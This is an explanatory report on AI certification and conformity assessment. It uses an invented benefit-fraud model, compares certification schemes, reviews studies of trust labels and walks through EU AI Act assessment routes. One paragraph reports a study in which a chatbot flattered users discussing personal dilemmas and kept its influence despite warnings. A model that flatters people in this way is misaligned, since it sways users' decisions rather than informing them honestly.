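# Certifying AI Systems: How Pilot Schemes Work and What Conformity Assessment Can Show

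## What certification is and who takes part in it

In certification, an independent body issues a written statement that something meets specified requirements. People rely on these statements when they lack the access or skill to check for themselves. AI certification can apply to an AI system or to the organisation that builds or runs one.

Certification is one part of conformity assessment, which means demonstrating whether a product, process, system, organisation or person meets specified requirements. The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000. ISO and IEC, the two international standards organisations that publish it, confirmed in 2025 that the text is still current. They write standards but don't issue certificates, and ISO's plain-language guide, also titled *Conformity assessment*, directs anyone who wants one to an outside body.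 The core of the vocabulary comes from an older guide on certifying traditional manufactured goods, and some of the difficulty in certifying AI stems from that origin.

### An invented example

Suppose a welfare office receives 200,000 benefit applications a year. Its staff can look closely at only a fraction of them, so the office buys a model that a software company trained on old applications with known outcomes. The model gives each new application a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the application more closely resembles past cases of fraud or error. The office picks a threshold, and every application that scores above it is flagged and goes to an investigator, who decides what happens next. A threshold that flags one application in twenty sends investigators 10,000 files a year.

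The software company is the provider, the party that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The office is the deployer, the party that uses it.

Flagging an honest applicant and missing a false claim both hurt people. The honest applicant may wait weeks for rent money and have to answer intrusive questions, while the public pays for the false claim. If the old files reflect past suspicion of one neighbourhood or nationality, the model can keep directing investigators to the same groups. An investigator who trusts the score too much can also refuse a claim on weak evidence.

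### From requirement to certificate

Every assessment starts from a specified requirement, which ISO/IEC 17000 defines as a stated need or expectation. It can be as exact as "no more than 3% of honest applicants receive a flag" or as loose as "staff can override the system". The specific thing that has to meet the requirement is called the object of conformity. It can be almost anything, including data, a design, a claim or a person.

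An assessor might check the 3% requirement by running the model on a sample of 5,000 past applications, following a written procedure, and counting the honest applicants it flags. This is testing, which means determining a characteristic of the object according to a procedure. The requirement about overrides calls for inspection, in which someone examines the object and relies on professional judgement where the requirement is general.

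Claims get their own pair of activities. Verification confirms a claim about something that has already happened, such as the company's figure for last year's error rate. Validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, for instance that a model built for one city will work in another. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for something else, the checking of a model on data that they kept out of its training.)

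Once an assessment has produced findings, somebody has to review whether the evidence is adequate, decide whether it shows that the object meets the requirements, and issue a statement of conformity. Issuing the statement is called attestation, and its specific name depends on who does it. It is a declaration when a company attests to its own product, and certification when an independent body attests to someone else's. Accreditation is an independent attestation that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in particular kinds of work.

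A statement of conformity does not by itself give a legal guarantee. Surveillance means repeating assessment activities to check whether the statement still holds. If it does not, the body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it.

It also matters who does the assessing. If the software company tests its own model, that is first-party assessment, even if it hires a consultant who works under its control. If the welfare office tests the model before buying, that is second-party assessment, because the office has an interest as a user. Consumer organisations and regulators acting to protect consumers can also be second parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object being assessed. ISO/IEC 17000 also distinguishes independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the result). An independent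 assessor may still lack impartiality, for example because it hopes for repeat business.

### The chain behind a certificate

Certification begins with requirements, often in a published standard. A scheme makes them usable by an assessor by describing the objects to be assessed, identifying the requirements that apply and setting the assessment method. The scheme owner develops and maintains these rules. It might be a government authority, a trade association or an assessment body, and it need not run the scheme itself. An assessment body then audits, tests or certifies, and an accreditation body checks the assessment body.

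*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report (CEN/CLC/TR 17894) from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, sorts this chain into five levels. Level 5 contains the requirements for the object itself, which the organisation behind it must meet. Level 4 contains special rules for assessing a particular field, and level 3 contains the general standards for assessment bodies. The assessment body, not the manufacturer, must meet both. Level 2 covers the activities, such as testing or certification, in which a body must prove its competence to be accredited. Level 1 contains the requirements for accreditation bodies, set out in ISO/IEC 17011.

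Different kinds of assessment body work to different standards:

- ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Conformity assessment* (2015), is for bodies that audit and certify management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, roles, controls and reviews for a subject such as quality or AI.
- ISO/IEC 17065, which the British standards body describes in BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services*, is for bodies that certify those three things.
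- ISO/IEC 17020, *Conformity assessment* (2026), is for inspection bodies.
- ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), is for laboratories.

CEN and CENELEC prefer ISO/IEC 17065 for independent assessment of the systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. That standard covers bodies that certify products, processes and services, and accreditation to certify management systems does not show that a body can certify a product.

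Accreditation is usually organised nationally. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the EU, a single national accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority, oversees private assessment bodies. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body. Britain's is UKAS. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011 so that a certificate from one country can be accepted in another. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over the worldwide arrangement from two older organisations, ILAC and IAF, on 1 January 2026.

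Certification involves two other parties. One is the certified party, which holds the certificate and usually shows it to others, and the other is whoever relies on it. In the example, the software company holds the certificate, the welfare office relies on it, and the applicants rely on the office. The applicants bear most of the harm from a bad model, but they do not choose the scheme or the assessor.

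### Two kinds of evidence, and two slippery words

Assessors can carry out a technical audit, which tests an AI system's behaviour, data, code or outputs. They can also use process-based assurance, which draws on documents, records and interviews to examine how an organisation builds, manages and monitors its AI. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, made much the same distinction between technology-oriented and process-oriented audits. He argued that a workable procedure needs both, and complained that researchers who study one seldom talk to those who study the other.

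Sources define "audit" and "assurance" differently. ISO/IEC 17000 defines an audit as any process of gathering relevant information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets the requirements, so a product can be audited as well as a management system. *AI auditing* (2024) reserves the term for independent assessments that aim at accountability, which a team inside the same company can carry out if it is separate enough from the engineers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws on accounting for its definitions. An audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance covers both outcomes and process throughout the system's life. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within assurance.

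Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "assurance" differently in *Frontier AI Auditing*, to mean the degree of confidence that an audit supports. Their levels rise as auditors accept fewer of the company's claims without checking them. Social scientists also use "audit" to mean a field experiment. Mökander cites one in which researchers answered job advertisements with similar invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

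An AI system may have "passed an audit" without the auditors ever running it. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes cases in which technical or institutional obstacles prevent auditors from examining the system itself, so they can vouch only for the provider's internal controls. The public may still expect an audit to guarantee that the service always works correctly.

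### Why AI strains the method

Standards depend on independent parties getting consistent results from the same method. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, note that many AI systems are probabilistic, so the same model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next. Engineers can force repeatable answers by fixing the random seed, the hardware and the software versions, but the test may then no longer resemble live service. The benefit model may well give the same file the same score every time, but its errors are still statistical, because nobody wrote a rule that picks out a given applicant, and some share of its flags will be wrong. Trained models also pose a problem for DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which relies on tracing requirements to code and back. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains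 that this tracing fails because a trained model's behaviour comes from training and from learned numerical weights, which no requirements document specifies. Bisconti and Galisai propose that assessors check whether measured properties stay within agreed limits instead of looking for identical outputs.

Inspection cannot fully predict an AI system's behaviour. Engineers can often reason mathematically about what ordinary software will do, but *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that neural networks generally don't allow comparable analysis, so assessors have to rely on tests. No finite number of passed tests can prove that a system never does something, though one counterexample can disprove it. Assessors already faced part of this problem with conventional software. According to CEN and CENELEC, assessors under Europe's former medical device rules insisted on examining the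 manufacturer's whole quality system for any device containing software, because software cannot be tested exhaustively. Conventional software at least has a design that an inspector can read, and a neural network's weights are a poor substitute for one.

Whether a given behaviour is acceptable depends on context. Bisconti and Galisai point out that an error rate acceptable in content moderation would be intolerable in medical diagnosis. A general AI standard can therefore name the property to measure but cannot set one limit for every sector. Context also matters within a sector. Suppose two welfare offices buy the same benefit model. In one, a flag leads an investigator to read the file that afternoon. In the other, a flag stops payment until somebody has time to review the case. The model's test results would be the same for both offices, but the harm from a wrong flag would differ.

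A certificate can also become outdated as companies update models, the mix of applicants shifts, and staff change how they use a score. Brundage and colleagues warn that, for the most capable AI systems, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A conclusion about the benefit model would probably stay accurate for longer, though a change in benefit rules could invalidate it overnight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) observes that the European assessment procedures presuppose a judgement at one point in time, which fits badly with a system that keeps learning after its sale. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes replacing the fixed certificate with a claim that has a stated level of confidence and an expiry date. The older vocabulary of certification already includes surveillance, suspension and expiry, but those tools work only if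 the certifier learns of a change before the people who rely on the certificate get hurt.

### Four certificates for one system

At least four certificates could cover the welfare office's system. All of them could be true at once, and a brochure could call the system "certified AI" on the basis of any one of them.

| Object of conformity | Statement on the certificate | What could still go wrong |
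|---|---|---|
| The organisation | The software company's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. | The company follows its procedures and still sells a weak model. |
| The model | At a threshold of 0.8, version 2.1 flagged no more than 3% of honest applicants in a test on 5,000 past applications. | The office lowers the threshold, or its applicants differ from those in the test. |
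| The application | The product, with its screens, logs and instructions, meets the scheme's requirements for benefit screening. | The office turns off the logs, or gives investigators no time to question a flag. |
| The deployment | In March, this office's use of the product met the scheme's requirements, given its own applicants, threshold and staff. | The benefit rules change in April. |

The software company would hold the first three certificates and could show them to every customer, while the office would hold the fourth. The fourth certificate comes closest to covering what an applicant waiting for rent money would want to know. It is also the hardest to issue in large numbers, because an assessor would have to repeat much of the work for each new office.

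## What existing AI certificates claim

The first thing to design in a certification scheme is the sentence that will appear on the certificate. Until the scheme owner has written it, nobody can work out which tests an assessor needs to run or what would count as a failure. For the welfare office's model, the text might read:

> An accredited laboratory ran version 2.1 of the benefit model on 5,000 of this office's past applications. At a threshold of 0.8, the model flagged no more than 3% of honest applicants. This result applies where an investigator reads each flagged file before any payment stops. It expires on 31 March 2028, or earlier if the company changes the model.

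This claim has five parts:

- The object is version 2.1 of the benefit model. Version 2.2 and the company's other products fall outside it.
- The requirement is a limit of 3% on wrong flags among honest applicants. The wording matters more than it may seem to. Suppose 190,000 of the 200,000 applicants are honest. Wrongly flagging 3% of them sends 5,700 honest people to investigators, which is more than half of the 10,000 files they can handle. "97% accurate" would hide that.
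- The evidence is a test that the laboratory ran itself. If its staff had only read the company's test report, the certificate would have to state that instead.
- The conditions of use are a threshold of 0.8 and an investigator who reads the file before payment stops.
- The period of validity ends on a date or when the model changes, whichever comes first.

Certificates often omit some of this. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) describes certificates by only three elements: what the auditors assess, which institution backs the assessment and how the assessment proceeds. The German research institute WIK, in *Trust in data processing*, notes that an IT seal verifies that a product or company met the criteria on a specific date. WIK found 49 seals and certificates that might suit small businesses. Some involved complex and costly procedures,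 while others were hard to judge at first sight, and buyers often had to do their own research to tell whether a seal met their needs.

### Current schemes compared

BSI, the British standards body, launched three AI schemes in October 2026. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) lists them as high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models (the kind behind chatbots) and product risk management. The titles alone show that the schemes cover different things, so a buyer told that a product has "BSI certification for AI" would need to ask which scheme it was.

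The biometrics scheme in the table below serves a legal requirement, while the others are voluntary. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* describes an evaluation of technical documentation, quality management systems and supporting evidence. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation body had granted it temporary accreditation for this work. The time limit on certificates comes from the AI Act, whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 44 Certificates*.

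Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, offers a mark for AI products, described in *AI Trust Mark in Practice*, its summary of a November 2025 webinar. Digital Promise, an American education non-profit, certifies classroom products on terms set out in *A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement*. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1, a scheme for AI agents. These are systems that take actions such as browsing the web or making purchases, often with little human oversight. The Digital Trust Label, from the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative foundation, covers digital services in general. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes the label's rules and then tests it on the public.

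| Scheme | Object | Evidence | Pass rule | Duration | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI, high-risk biometrics | A biometric AI system | Technical documents, quality management system, supporting evidence | The system complies with the EU AI Act | At most four years, renewable after reassessment | CE marking |
| Nemko AI Trust Mark | An AI product and its AI features | Documents on impact, risk, data, testing, instructions and record keeping | Procedures meet criteria that get stricter across three risk levels | No period given | The mark |
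| AIUC-1 | A particular agent deployment | Technical tests by AIUC, plus an audit of policies and controls | The agent and its controls conform to the AIUC-1 requirements | 12 months, with tests at least every three months | A trustmark, which some companies can show on a public registry |
| Digital Promise, Responsibly Designed AI | A classroom product | Evidence from the applicant, which Digital Promise's experts assess | Evidence for all five requirements | No period given | A digital badge |
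| Digital Trust Label, as of 2023 | A digital product or service | A third-party audit against 35 criteria | The applicant fixes any failures and a committee checks the report | Three years, with two audits in that time | A label with four headings |

The AIUC-1 entries draw on material from several firms that work with the scheme. Schellman, the first firm to offer the audit, describes it in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* gives the validity period. The audit firm Sensiba explains that the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which then issues the certificate. Companies already listed on the Cloud Security Alliance's public security registry can add the AIUC-1 trustmark to their listing.

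Nemko's mark goes on a product, but most of the evidence for it concerns how the applicant works. Nemko Digital says its assessors check that the company has procedures and can justify them, but don't test the model for bias or performance. The applicant does have to supply its own testing procedures and results, so the assessors could see a bad result if the company looked for the problem and included what it found.

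Some schemes also let applicants fix problems during the assessment and still pass. Under AIUC-1, AIUC's staff look for gaps, help the company close them and only then run the technical tests. Applicants for the Digital Trust Label likewise fix whatever the auditors find before they receive the label. This is a sensible way to improve products, but a buyer can't tell from the mark how many problems the assessors found.

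Some requirements can also be met with documentation. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse of the agent for cyberattacks. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser warns buyers that documentation alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society, and advises them to look at the specific tests behind those requirements.

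A more basic gap is that neither Nemko Digital's summary nor Digital Promise's announcement includes an expiry date for its mark, although both concern products that their makers can update at any time. By comparison, a certificate for a company's AI management system lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

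### The exact claim and the buyer's reading of it

To earn Digital Promise's badge, a company must provide evidence of five things: transparency about data collection and use, transparency about its plans for data breaches, inclusive development with monitoring for algorithmic bias, clear labels on generative AI features, and educators' ability to change or override the AI's outputs. Lorne Rodriguez, who manages generative AI for teaching at Chicago Public Schools, welcomed the badge as a way to validate that tools' use of AI is "fair, unbiased, and beneficial to all students".

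That goes well beyond the five requirements. A company that monitors its product for bias may find a lot of it. None of the requirements concerns whether pupils learn more with the product than without it, so they don't support the word "beneficial". Rodriguez knew the scheme, having helped to assess applications in its pilot. Luke Mund of Denver Public Schools made a more modest claim in the same announcement, calling the certification "a valuable data point in our reviews".

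Firms that sell AIUC-1 audits differ in how they describe what the certificate shows. On the narrowest reading, it states that a particular deployment of an agent met AIUC's requirements at the time of the audit. CompliancePoint presents it as proof that an organisation takes AI governance seriously and has implemented and tested its risk controls, which is a claim about the organisation. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* presents it as a way to show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". BSI itself audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls, while AIUC tests the agent.

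ElevenLabs, a certified voice AI firm, reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories, "demonstrating robustness for enterprise deployment". The number of tests doesn't show how often the agents failed or how serious the failures were, and a buyer would want to know both.

A buyer's most likely mistake is to assume that the trustmark on a company's website covers whatever agent the company is selling. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to put forward, with which tools and data flows. Schellman says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, but only the scope of the audit shows which agent the certificate covers. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditors covered, and to request the evidence from the latest quarterly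 retest, because the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit.

### How people read AI labels

Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss residents who matched the population by age and gender. Each survey participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. Participants rated their trust in each system from 0 to 100, learned about the Digital Trust Label, and rated the same systems again, assuming the systems had received the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 in the high-stakes cases and from 66.7 to 73.3 in the low-stakes cases.

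Participants favoured the label more than its contents justified. About 71% said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if the system had the label, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. In the interviews, 11 of the 12 people found that "security" meant roughly what they had expected, but only 2 found the same for "fair user interaction", whose criteria include equal treatment of users and no price discrimination based on their data. Some interviewees wanted accuracy figures, which the label did not provide, and worried that people would trust it blindly without them.

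The survey had no control group. Everyone rated the systems before and after seeing the label, so some may have raised their scores because they guessed that the researchers expected it. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this by showing the label to only some participants. They ran three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. The first two used an invented system called MyJob that decides which job applicants get an interview. In the first, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, a label that also named seven principles of trustworthy AI, but gave no test results, raised it by 0.55 points more than a plain label did.

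The largest experiment, on a sample that matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, also measured how a label on one system affects ratings of another without one. Participants rated two invented systems in turn, which either judged applications for jobs and degree courses or recommended music and series. Those who saw a label on the first system rated its competence 5.06 out of 7, against 4.27 among those who saw no label. They then rated an unlabelled second system 3.92, against 4.21 in the other group. A good system can therefore lose trust merely because it is still awaiting assessment. The stakes did not change the label's effect in this experiment, whereas Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger effect in high-stakes cases.

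Labels also affect what people believe about qualities that no assessor has checked. In the study by De Almeida and colleagues, the label also raised emotional trust, measured by agreement with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for car AI that used one word or the other. People who read "trustworthy" saw the technology as more benevolent, but the word did not significantly change their judgements of specific driving scenarios. Scheme owners might do better to avoid the word "trust", which appears in the names of three of the five marks in the table.

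The evidence on whether labels work is mixed. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted verification of the AI system, but they understood verification seals least. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews similarly mixed results, including research on a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing because people already consider the system trustworthy. If this holds for AI certificates, a mark increases trust most in the systems that people would otherwise trust least, which is helpful only if the assessment behind it is sound.

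Changing people's attitudes may not change their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot that flattered them. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered their trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reduce the chatbot's influence on them. A notice that they were talking to an AI did not change their perceptions. The study tested warnings rather than certificates, but its result is a reason for caution about any study that measures only self-reported trust.

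The experiments by Scharowski and de Almeida and their colleagues show that a label can raise trust. A bigger gap in the evidence is whether a label helps people tell a good system from a bad one, which is the purpose of certification. The experiments can't show this because the systems described to participants were hypothetical, so the label could not be accurate or inaccurate.

### Pass mark, graded label or published report

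Most of these schemes issue a pass mark, which a product either has or lacks. This suits a legal minimum and readers who will only glance at the mark, and the scheme owner has to defend only one threshold for each requirement. In Germany, the MISSION KI initiative is developing a voluntary minimum standard for low-risk AI. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* presents the standard as a way for companies to stand out from competitors.

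A pass mark has the drawback of not showing how comfortably a system passed. A benefit model that wrongly flags 2.9% of honest applicants gets the same mark as one that flags 0.5%, though for 190,000 honest people the difference is more than 4,500 unnecessary investigations a year. The absence of a mark is also hard to interpret in a voluntary scheme, since the maker may have failed the assessment or never applied. De Almeida and colleagues found that unlabelled systems lost trust, but they told participants that the system had no certification label, and few sellers will tell buyers that.

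Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, argues for graded labels based on a preregistered experiment. In it, 100 German speakers rated invented smart fridges and voice assistants that had a red, yellow or green label, or none. Trust, acceptance, intention to use and willingness to pay all rose with the grade. Products without a label scored about the same as those with a yellow one, so people seem to assume that an unknown product is middling. A maker who expects a red label therefore has good reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, and grading works best when every product has to carry a grade.

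Someone also has to decide what the colours mean. Pfeuffer told participants that the label combined the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, but deliberately gave no thresholds or formula, reasoning that objective ones do not yet exist. Participants' trust still varied with the colours. This should worry a scheme owner as much as encourage one, because buyers will apparently respond to a grade whether or not a defensible calculation supports it. Such a calculation would be awkward for the benefit model. One version might miss more fraud and another might flag more honest people, and both could be graded yellow even though the treasury and the applicants would not agree that they were equally good.

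A label can show the separate measurements, such as accuracy and power use, next to the letter grade. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews with 16 people about prototypes of labels like this. Some interviewees worried that the technical figures would overwhelm ordinary users or fail to interest them.

A published report can cover all five parts of the claim, including the failures that the company fixed along the way. Of the three formats, only a report would answer Zeltser's questions about scope, and it lets outsiders check the assessor's reasoning. The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed also wanted much of this information, such as who awards the label and how the auditors weigh the criteria. But few members of the public have the time or expertise to read technical documentation, and companies may resist publishing details that would help competitors or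 attackers.

The best choice for the welfare office is probably a pass mark that links to a published report, which opens with the full five-part claim. The office's buyers can be expected to read several pages before they spend public money. Applicants need something shorter, but a logo that raises their trust in the model is of little use to them because they can't apply to a different office. A letter about a flagged claim could instead give the measured rate of wrong flags and explain how to challenge the decision.

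## What European law requires to be assessed, and by whom

The EU's AI Act requires its own assessment, whatever certificates the welfare office asks for. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. From then on, a provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it or putting it into service. For most of the public-sector uses that the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body.

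Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses what. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the original wording, with a notice that it does not yet reflect the changes of July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made those changes, replacing the paragraph on AI inside regulated products. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amendments marked up in the Act's text.

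### The path through Article 43

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. A system is high-risk if its use appears in *Annex III*, a list of 25 sensitive uses in eight areas, or if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs third-party assessment under EU product law. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

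Three questions then settle the route:

1. Do the product laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, cover the system? If so, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, with additions from the AI Act. Since the 2026 amendment, this holds even if the use also appears in *Annex III*.
2. If not, is the use one of the three listed biometric ones: remote identification, categorisation by sensitive attributes, or emotion recognition? A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, may choose between assessing itself and going to a notified body. Any other provider must go to a notified body.
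3. Does the system have any other listed use? Then the provider assesses itself, under the procedure called internal control.

Twenty-two of the 25 listed uses fall under the third question. They include deciding who gets into a school, marking exams, evaluating eligibility for benefits, examining asylum applications, helping police estimate whether somebody will reoffend, and helping judges research facts and interpret the law. The Commission can move any of these uses to the notified-body procedure without a new law from Parliament and Council, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

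### Internal control and the notified-body procedure

*Annex VI* sets out three steps for internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the essential requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. It also verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation.

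A conscientious company may assess its own model well, and it knows the model better than an outside assessor would. But it also decides which inconvenient results to investigate further.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the notified-body procedure, which covers the same subjects but puts an outside body in charge of the assessment. The notified body assesses the quality management system and, on a separate application, the technical documentation of the AI system. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires that. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and made a reasoned request.

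Suppose the benefit model wrongly flags 3% of honest applicants overall, and the company has never broken the figure down by district. Under internal control, the company decides whether its documentation needs the breakdown, whereas a notified body could insist on it.

A system that passes receives a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". As the name suggests, the body may have reached its conclusion from documents without running the model. The certificate has to identify the system and give the assessment's conclusions and any conditions for the certificate's validity. This covers much of the five-part claim described earlier, but Annex VII doesn't require the certificate to include a measured error rate. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

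After issuing the certificate, the notified body makes follow-up visits, which have no equivalent under internal control. It periodically audits the quality management system, can enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its AI, and may run more tests on the certified systems. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

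### Biometric systems for police and migration authorities

A provider can normally choose any notified body, so the assessor depends on the provider for business. Article 43 makes an exception for biometric systems that law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use. For these systems, the market surveillance authority, which is the public authority that enforces the Act, acts as the notified body. For EU institutions, that authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor. A company selling facial recognition to a police force therefore can't seek out a lenient assessor. The drawback is that the same authority may later have to investigate a product it approved.

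The exception doesn't cover lie detectors for border officials or tools that help them judge asylum applications, which go through internal control. It also applies only when a provider uses the notified-body procedure. Once harmonised standards cover all the requirements for biometric systems, a provider that applies those standards in full could choose internal control instead, even for a system it sells to the police.

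### The benefit model on this path

*Annex III* includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that looks for signs of fraud in benefit applications and flags some for a human case handler, who then takes over. The Commission treats this system as high-risk because a flag can expose an applicant to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The software company therefore has little room to argue that its model is not high-risk because it only selects files and an investigator decides.

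According to the same page, a tool that translates applications is exempt, and so is one that summarises medical reports for a case handler who must review the relevant information anyway. A tool that only works out which member of staff should handle a file is outside the listed use. The exception for detecting financial fraud is part of the entry on credit scoring, so a supplier of benefit software can't rely on it.

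No product law covers the model, and it is not biometric, so the software company assesses its own model under internal control. Adding a face scan to confirm an applicant's identity would not change this, because the list excludes one-to-one verification. If the office had built the model itself, it would be the provider and would assess its own work.

A CE marking on the product would be based on that self-assessment. When a notified body has taken part, its identification number follows the marking, so buyers can tell whether one was involved.

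Any third-party certificate for the benefit model would be voluntary, and a notified body could not issue one in its official capacity. When a member state designates a notified body, it specifies the body's scope with codes from a list that the European Parliament and Council added in 2026. The list has 11 codes for AI under product laws, three for biometric systems, and others for the underlying technology, such as systems that process text or structured data. None covers benefits, education or justice as a field of use.

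Once the model is on the market, market surveillance authorities can still investigate it, and bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can obtain the documentation through them. The welfare office must separately assess the effects on fundamental rights before it uses the system.

The 2026 amendment also makes it easier to test for some kinds of bias. To find out whether the model flags people of one ethnic origin more often, a tester may need to know applicants' ethnic origin, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The office, as a deployer, may now process such data for this purpose, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must not give other parties access to the data. This protects applicants but could make it harder for an outside laboratory to run the test, so a scheme owner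 should decide early who will run it and where.

### When the rules start

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including the benefit model, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

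Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems that public authorities will use, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A hiring tool for private employers has no such deadline and could stay outside the rules for as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

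The relevant date is when the provider first put that type and model on the EU market, not when each sale took place. If the software company sold version 2.1 to one office in 2026, it could sell the unchanged version to another in 2029 without having assessed it under the Act. An office that buys during those years should ask whether the company has completed internal control, and can make completion a condition of the contract.

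### AI inside regulated products

Medical devices and lifts already go through assessments under their own laws, and the EU wanted to spare manufacturers duplicate assessments. Jacobs and colleagues mapped the procedures that AI in these products would go through. Most of the procedures come from a common set of eight modules, labelled A to H, and manufacturers can often choose among several. For example, under module B a notified body examines a type of product, while module H relies on the manufacturer's full quality assurance system.

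Their criticism starts from the difficulty of testing AI. A single inspection reveals too little about a system that keeps learning, or whose workings nobody can understand. The assessor also needs to examine how the organisation deals with unexpected behaviour and return to check whether it follows its own procedures, and the notified-body procedure in the AI Act provides for both.

Jacobs and colleagues found that many of the product procedures (modules B, C, F and G) involve no mandatory audit or surveillance of the quality management system. The original Article 43(3) of the AI Act added only the Act's provisions on technical documentation, data access and testing to these procedures. A product with an AI safety component could therefore pass without any assessor examining how the company managed its AI.

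The Commission's proposal to amend the Act included an audit of the quality management system but deleted the provisions on documentation and testing. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite weakness, because the notified body for a product assessed under module H could approve the organisation without having to examine the AI system. They argued that both the audit and the examination of the AI system should be mandatory.

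The article came out in July 2026, but the journal had accepted it in March, before legislators settled the final text. The adopted paragraph largely answers this criticism. It requires an assessment of the quality management system, applies the surveillance provisions of Annex VII, and keeps the provisions on documentation, access and testing. On paper, a notified body must now assess both the organisation and the system.

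How much this achieves will depend on practice, because a notified body has to run its own tests only if the provider's are unsatisfactory. Otherwise, it can still examine the system mostly by reading documents. The European Parliament and Council also told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already gives equal protection and AI Act requirements can be limited. The requirements it may limit include Article 17, on quality management.

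Some product laws also let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. The amended AI Act keeps that option, provided that the standards applied also cover all the Act's requirements for the system. Annex VII requires a notified body to audit the quality management system, but the new paragraph does not specify who does this when no notified body is involved, though it is presumably the manufacturer.

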